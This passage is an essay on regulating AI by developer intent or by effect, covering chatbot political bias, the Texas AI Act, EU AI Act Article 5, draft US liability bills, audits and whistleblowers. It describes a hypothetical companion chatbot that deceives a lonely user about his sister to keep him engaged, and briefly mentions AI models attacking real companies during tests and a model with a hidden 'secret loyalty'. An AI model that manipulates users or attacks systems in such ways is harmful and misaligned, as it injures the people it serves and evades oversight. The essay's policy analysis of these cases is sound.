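The order's supporters had some evidence of a problem. In 2024, the researcher David Rozado gave political orientation tests to 24 chatbots and similar models, and most scored left of centre. Earlier that year, Google's Gemini had depicted America's founders and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where a range was clearly wrong. It had deliberately sought variety but had not intended these images, and it isn't obvious whether a developer in that position has "intentionally encoded" a judgment.

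The order's word "intentionally" also calls for evidence of intent, which tests of a model's answers can't provide. Bladon and Bent had access to the models themselves, before and after post-training, and still couldn't distinguish a target of the training from a side effect. An agency that only uses the finished chatbot would have less evidence.

Buyl and colleagues object to neutrality as a goal. They argue that people define it according to their own culture and ideology, so politicians could easily abuse a rule that requires it. They would prefer that developers disclose the choices that affect a model's politics and that users have a variety of models. The order illustrates their worry, because the "dogmas" it names, such as diversity, equity and inclusion, are all associated with the left. But developers can comply partly by disclosing such things as the system prompt, which is some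 of what Buyl and colleagues want. The order's supporters can also argue that a government is entitled to decide what it buys with public money.

Complete neutrality is probably impossible. A chatbot asked whether China is an autocracy can say yes, say no or avoid the question, and each choice will look biased to somebody. Giving both sides equal space doesn't help when one side has the facts wrong. We might ask chatbots to be accurate about facts and balanced about values, but people disagree about which questions are factual.

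Consistency is a more modest aim, and researchers can test for it. Frank paired sensitive questions about China with similar ones about the West. One pair covered Tiananmen Square and the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in 1970, and another covered the repression in Xinjiang and America's internment of people of Japanese descent. A model that answers one question in a pair and refuses the other has a double standard, even if nobody can define a neutral answer to either.

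Choosing the pairs takes judgement too. Soldiers killed four students at Kent State, and hundreds of people or more around Tiananmen Square, so someone could fairly object that chatbots should answer questions about the two events differently. Small tests can also mislead. When Frank screened models with eight questions of each kind, double standards about China seemed widespread. With 32 of each, they were concentrated in a few Chinese models and absent from the leading Western ones.

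### Evidence that would settle a case

Suppose a chatbot refuses to criticise one particular president. An outsider who wanted to know whether somebody had designed the refusals could look for these kinds of evidence, from the strongest to the weakest:

1. Records of the decision, such as an email, a written policy or testimony under oath. These can show that someone asked for the refusals and also why, although people sometimes disguise their reasons even in private.
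2. The instructions, filters and training examples that the company actually used, with a log of who changed them and when. These would show that someone chose the behaviour, but usually not the motive. A version that the company publishes is weaker evidence, because it may be incomplete.
3. Saved copies of the model from each stage of training. Testing them in order would show when the refusals began. Without the training examples from that stage, the refusals could still be a side effect.
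4. A natural experiment, such as a new law that binds only some developers, after which only their models begin to refuse.
5. Matched questions about other presidents. These can rule out general caution, but leave several other explanations.
6. A correlation between models' politics and their developers' countries, which is compatible with almost every explanation.
7. The chatbot's own account of why it refused, which is worth very little.

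Companies hold nearly all the evidence in the first three groups, so outsiders mostly have to combine weaker evidence. For DeepSeek, outsiders can point to a law that requires censorship, official audits, refusals concentrated on subjects the government suppresses, and an error message that only a filter would produce. Together, these make it almost certain that somebody designed at least some of the censorship. They don't show that every false answer was designed, since models also invent things about subjects that no government cares about.

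Outsiders have little evidence of why chatbots refused to write the flyers about the Thai king beyond matched questions and the explanations in the chatbots' replies. The developers could learn much more by searching their training examples for mentions of him. If they found examples of refusals to criticise him, they could ask the people who wrote them why. If they found none, they could retrain a copy of the model without the general training on avoiding danger and see whether it would write the flyer.

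## Laws and incentives that depend on motive

An outsider who can't tell why a chatbot misbehaves may choose the wrong way to stop it. Suppose a tester finds that a chatbot gives wrong doses for a common medicine. If the cause is a fault, the tester should tell the developer, who will want to repair it and test the next version more carefully. If an employee put the wrong doses there on purpose, a report that reaches him only warns him that someone has noticed. He should lose his access, and anyone tempted to copy him should expect punishment. If the developer skipped checks to reach the top of a ranking first, repairing this fault won't make the developer more careful next time, but the people who run the ranking could help by marking models down for wrong doses.

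The wrong remedy can make things worse. The threat of prison doesn't help an engineer find a mistake she doesn't know about, and it may discourage her from admitting the mistake once she finds it.

Legislators can't learn every developer's motive in advance, so they have to decide what a regulator or victim must prove. Courts usually consider intention rather than motive, so someone who kills a relative on purpose is a murderer whether he wanted revenge or the inheritance. Legislators can also write rules that depend only on what happened.

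### Intent in Texas, effects in Europe

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or crime. It also prohibits systems intended to discriminate unlawfully, but a worse result for one group is "not sufficient by itself" to show that intent.

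Two of the prohibitions apply only if the developer's "sole intent" was unlawful. One covers systems for violating constitutional rights, and the other covers systems for making illegal sexual images, including deepfakes. The second might cover a "nudify" app, but it almost certainly would not cover a general image editor such as Grok's, which has other purposes, however many people used it to undress strangers in images.

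According to Baker Botts' *Texas Enacts Responsible AI Governance Act*, an earlier proposal would have imposed sweeping requirements like the European Union's. The law firm sees the change to a rule based on intent as an effort to leave room for innovation. Yet such a rule leaves out the inadvertent harm that witnesses had warned about. An official analysis of the bill for the Texas Legislature records their warnings about AI that "may inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make bad decisions.

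Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation before he can sue. The maximum penalty is $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $200,000 for one it couldn't, with up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. He can't seek a penalty over an undeployed system, so an attack by an unreleased model during testing would carry no penalty under the Act, even if somebody had intended the attack.

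Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative systems "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. The words about effect were added later. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament's amendments extended the original proposal to unintended harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

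The ban on "manipulative AI" is still narrow. According to *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, it does not cover most of the consumer internet, because a regulator has to prove much more than influence. The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

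### Liability for unintended actions

A third approach is to make developers pay for harm they did not intend. In the United States, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, released a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and calls it the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The bill would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the Commerce Secretary to block a dangerous model.

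None of this is law, and with one Republican supporter, the draft is far from having a majority. Even if Congress passed it unchanged, most measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. The draft would leave stronger state laws in place. The sponsors called their earlier outline "a floor – not a ceiling" when they announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

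Other legislators have taken similar steps. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for one after recent incidents with AI agents, some of which happened during testing. The EU's revised rules on defective products, due to apply from December 9, 2026, will fill part of the gap because they cover software and do not require an injured person to prove fault.

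### A chatbot that manipulates its users

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot. Whenever one lonely man tries to end a conversation, it falsely tells him that his sister has stopped caring about him. After some months he breaks off contact with her, stops seeing his doctor and ends up in hospital. The developer may have wanted to hurt people, or a manager may have told the chatbot to make users feel guilty about leaving because that sells subscriptions. Or nobody may have asked for the behaviour, and the chatbot may have learned it because the company trained it to keep people talking.

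| Why the chatbot did it | Texas Act | Article 5 of the EU AI Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer wanted users to hurt themselves | Banned, if the attorney general can prove the aim | Banned | Aimed at unintended actions, so other laws would matter more |
| A manager wanted users to stay | Probably allowed | Probably banned | The developer may owe nothing to the user himself |
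| Training produced it and nobody wanted it | Allowed | Possibly banned | The developer may owe nothing to the user himself |

The Texas Act would do little for this man. Avoiding a doctor may not count as physical self-harm. Even if he had cut himself, the manager would have been indifferent to the harm but not aiming at it, since her aim was to sell subscriptions. His family might still sue under ordinary negligence law.

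Article 5 fits the case better. A false statement about his sister is plainly deceptive, and the European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the ban, includes serious damage to physical or psychological health among the harms covered. If nobody wanted the behaviour, though, the company could argue that its chatbot was not "purposefully" manipulative. A regulator could reply that the ban also covers deceptive techniques, and that its reference to effect would add little if every case required a purpose.

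The regulator would also have to show that the chatbot changed what the man did, since he might have broken with his sister anyway. The company's own experiments could help. Suppose it had randomly given half of its users a version without the guilt-inducing messages. If 2% of those users cut off a relative, compared with 5% of the others, the messages would account for about three in five of the breaks in the second group. The experiment couldn't identify which breaks the messages caused, but Article 5 also covers effects on groups.

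The man might have no claim under the draft SAFE AI Act, because he is a customer and the draft concerns third parties. His sister would have a stronger claim if the chatbot used his email to send her insults in his name. The final wording could change this. The draft seems better suited to AI systems that break into strangers' computers. If it had been law when Claude models attacked real companies during tests, those companies could perhaps have claimed compensation without waiting for Anthropic to decide whether its models had been mistaken or reckless.

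### Should a law require proof of intent?

The main argument for requiring intent is fairness. Most people think that someone who tries to hurt others deserves worse treatment than someone who makes an honest mistake. Developers can't predict everything a model will write, and a small company might not survive a large penalty for one bad answer. Another argument is economic. A developer that has to pay for all the harm its product causes, but can't charge for all the benefit, may withdraw a product that does more good than harm, such as a chatbot that helps thousands of people with depression but harms a few of them.

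Supporters of effect-based rules can answer that compensation isn't punishment. A company can pay an injured person, and insure itself against such claims, without anyone calling it wicked. Without compensation, the victim bears the cost of the honest mistake, which doesn't seem fairer. The economic argument is harder to answer, but legislators could address it by limiting the damages for especially useful products, as some do for vaccines.

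Intent is also hard to prove. The best evidence is in the company's own emails and training records, but a manager can try to keep users talking without ever writing down that she doesn't care whether they are harmed. After a complaint, the Texas attorney general can demand that a company describe a system's intended use and known limitations, but the company writes these descriptions itself, and they are mostly "high-level". He can also request other documents he reasonably needs.

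Defenders of intent rules reply that courts routinely infer intent, as when they convict people of fraud without a confession, based on what those people knew and did. A royal commission with the power to question ministers found clear warnings in the Robodebt files. But few investigators have such powers, and the government appointed that commission only in 2022, eight years after the government's lawyers had warned it.

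A rule about intent may also reward a company for avoiding safety tests. An executive who stops tests early learns less about the risks, which can make intent harder to prove. The Texas Act tries to encourage testing by excusing a company that discovers its violation through tests or a user's complaint. This exemption fits oddly with a rule about intent, since a person who intends a violation doesn't need a test to discover it. It makes more sense if one employee committed the violation on purpose and the rest of the company found out later.

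Whether a law requires proof of intent can change what a company that cares only about money will do. Suppose a fault in its chatbot will cost ten people $500,000 each, and a repair would cost the company $1 million. If each case counts as a violation with a penalty of $200,000, the company risks $2 million. But if the attorney general must prove intent and can do so only one time in 20, the expected penalty is $100,000, and leaving the fault is cheaper. If the victims can instead recover their losses without proving intent, and half of them succeed, the company should expect to pay $2.5 million, so it will make the repair.

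This reasoning applies less well to actors with other motives. A founder who wants control of a powerful technology may treat the $2.5 million as a minor expense. A government pays compensation with taxpayers' money. Someone who wants to cause harm may not care how much they have to pay. Also, no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than everything it owned.

Legislators can set different rules for different cases. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies. Such a duty usually requires a developer to act as a careful one would. The executive who stopped her tests could then be held liable without proof that she wanted anyone hurt, but a developer that took every reasonable precaution would not be.

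Another option is to make the penalty depend on intent. The July version of Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which she has since revised, did this for developers that disobeyed an emergency order about a dangerous model. Her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for any violation, and criminal liability for wilful ones. This division seems best because victims shouldn't have to prove a developer's intent to get compensation, while the state should have to prove a good deal about someone's state of mind before imprisoning them.

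### Pressure from outside and motives within

All these laws try to change what developers do, regardless of what they want. In 2017, Seth Baum argued that researchers had focused too much on such measures, which he called extrinsic because they impose constraints or incentives on people who may not want to make AI safe. Intrinsic measures encourage people to want to make it safe. A fine for skipping a safety test is an extrinsic measure, while an intrinsic one would be persuading engineers that careful testing is part of being a good engineer. Public shaming is also extrinsic because it works as a penalty, although it may gradually change what people think is right.

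Baum thought that intrinsic motives could determine whether the extrinsic measures succeed. Suppose a law requires eight weeks of safety tests. An executive who wants a safe model will use that time to look for faults, but one who only wants to obey the law can run easy tests, and an inspector may not notice the difference.

Baum also noted that developers have reason to hide from penalties but to come forward for rewards, so a regulator should find it easier to identify those who deserve rewards than those who deserve penalties. However, a reward for safety would also attract companies that only look safe, just as investors' enthusiasm for AI attracted companies that barely used it. And a penalty imposed after the harm is useless if the harm is bad enough, because in the extreme case nobody would be alive to enforce it.

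Outside pressure can also backfire. In 1971, the psychologist Edward Deci paid students to solve puzzles that other students solved for nothing. When the payments stopped, the paid students spent less free time on the puzzles than before he paid them. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. About twice as many parents came late, and they didn't become punctual again when the fine ended. Apparently, parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine led them to treat the extra time as a service they were paying for.

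Deci tested only 24 students, and neither experiment involved engineers or large companies, but a similar change could happen in an AI laboratory. If a regulator charged a fixed sum for each dangerous answer, a team that had been ashamed of such answers might start to budget for them. A large fine would probably still reduce dangerous answers, but a small one might lead to more of them than no fine at all.

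Pressure can also provoke organised resistance. Baum gives the example of American environmentalists, who proposed taxes on pollution partly because they expected industry to prefer a tax to a ban, but industry largely avoided the taxes too. Developers who feel that outsiders despise them may also stop listening to good advice.

A rule doesn't always weaken people's own motives. They can learn from it what their profession expects, and may come to agree. The NeurIPS requirement to discuss harmful effects was an extrinsic incentive, because authors who ignored it risked rejection, but it may have led some authors to take an interest in those effects.

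Intrinsic measures do nothing about a person who already wants to cause harm, and a developer who sincerely wants to be careful may still hurry if a rival is close behind. Persuasion can also backfire. Fear of powerful AI was one reason OpenAI's founders decided to build it, so teaching people to fear a technology may add competitors unless it also persuades them that others can be trusted with it too.

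### Audits under the White House accord

Some safeguards work without anyone knowing a developer's motive. An auditor can check whether a company's controls would stop a model from attacking a real computer, and the answer doesn't depend on why the company built the model.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of controls and says the accord leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".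 A "morally binding" agreement has no legal penalty, so compliance depends on the companies' conscience, their concern for their reputation and their fear of stricter rules.

In December, the government set the accord's first deadlines. According to Reuters, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. This makes it harder to tell whether a company chose a strict auditor, though it may be sensible because auditors need time to prepare.

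The accord's auditors will presumably also lack some of the tools they need. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed federal framework and found that its audits and risk evaluations relied on methods that did not yet exist. The accord's auditors can check whether a company did what it promised, but they will find it harder to say whether a model is safe.

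Two weeks before the accord, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The coalition wanted mandatory, independent audits. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and it can leave a voluntary scheme if it dislikes the result.

Even so, an audit is most useful for a company that wants to avoid accidents and is willing to hear bad news. It will do much less to restrain a leader who wants power and controls what the auditor sees. An auditor might catch a secret loyalty in a model, but only with deep access and better methods. A company that wants prestige can pass the audit and advertise the result. The accord also leaves out criminals, foreign developers and smaller companies, and audits of developers don't show what a government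 does with the AI it buys.

### Published instructions and change logs

A company can also publish its chatbot's system prompt, as xAI did with Grok's. The "Woke AI" order and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both treat system prompts as something a government can oversee. System prompts appeal to regulators because anyone can read them.

*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 research papers that made claims about what such instructions achieve, and found that the claims often conflicted. Some studies found that instructions reduced unsafe answers or bias, while others found that models didn't follow them or became more biased. The paper warns that regulating the text of instructions doesn't guarantee how a model behaves, and that relying on it may create a "false sense of control".

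They also point out that most providers keep their instructions secret and that several parties may instruct the same model. A developer sets basic rules, a company that builds an app adds more, and the user adds preferences. Possibly none of them can see everything the others wrote. If an airline's chatbot misleads a customer, the airline could publish all of its own instructions without revealing the line that caused the problem.

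Providers can also rewrite instructions within hours, so a single published version soon goes out of date. A change log would record who changed what, and when. To expose tampering, the provider could add to each entry a short code computed from the previous entry. Anyone who altered an old entry would then have to recompute every later code. If the provider also sent each new code to an outside body, that body could detect such a change without seeing the instructions.

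Such a log might have shown quickly who changed Grok's instructions in May 2025, but not whether Musk would have approved. Logs are most useful against an insider who acts without permission. They don't restrain a leader who is entitled to make the change and is happy for people to know. They also don't reveal a slant from training unless the company logs its training data as well. Logs may even help a government that wants political control. China's regulator already uses its access to companies' systems to check that they censor what it wants censored.

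### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that audits and logs can't, because they hear people explain their decisions. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees regardless of their motives for reporting, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. This is sensible, because an email is equally good evidence when the employee who supplies it holds a grudge, and a company could otherwise spend the whole dispute attacking the employee's character.

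In the United States, whistleblower protection depends on where a person works and whom they tell. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to managers who can address it. It would probably not cover an employee who took the concern to METR, the outside evaluator at the centre of the OpenAI dismissals, because METR is not a public authority. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill released in June also included whistleblower protections, but Congress has not passed it.

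Employees can't expose a plan that a small group keeps from them, and they may not want to expose one whose motive they share. Hundreds of OpenAI employees, for example, had shares to sell when they demanded Altman's return, and researchers competing to be first with a famous proof are unlikely to report one another for ambition. Whistleblower protection also helps least where governments use AI for security. An engineer who learns that her country's police are misusing facial recognition may commit a crime by saying so, and in an autocracy the officials who receive her report may be the ones who ordered the system.
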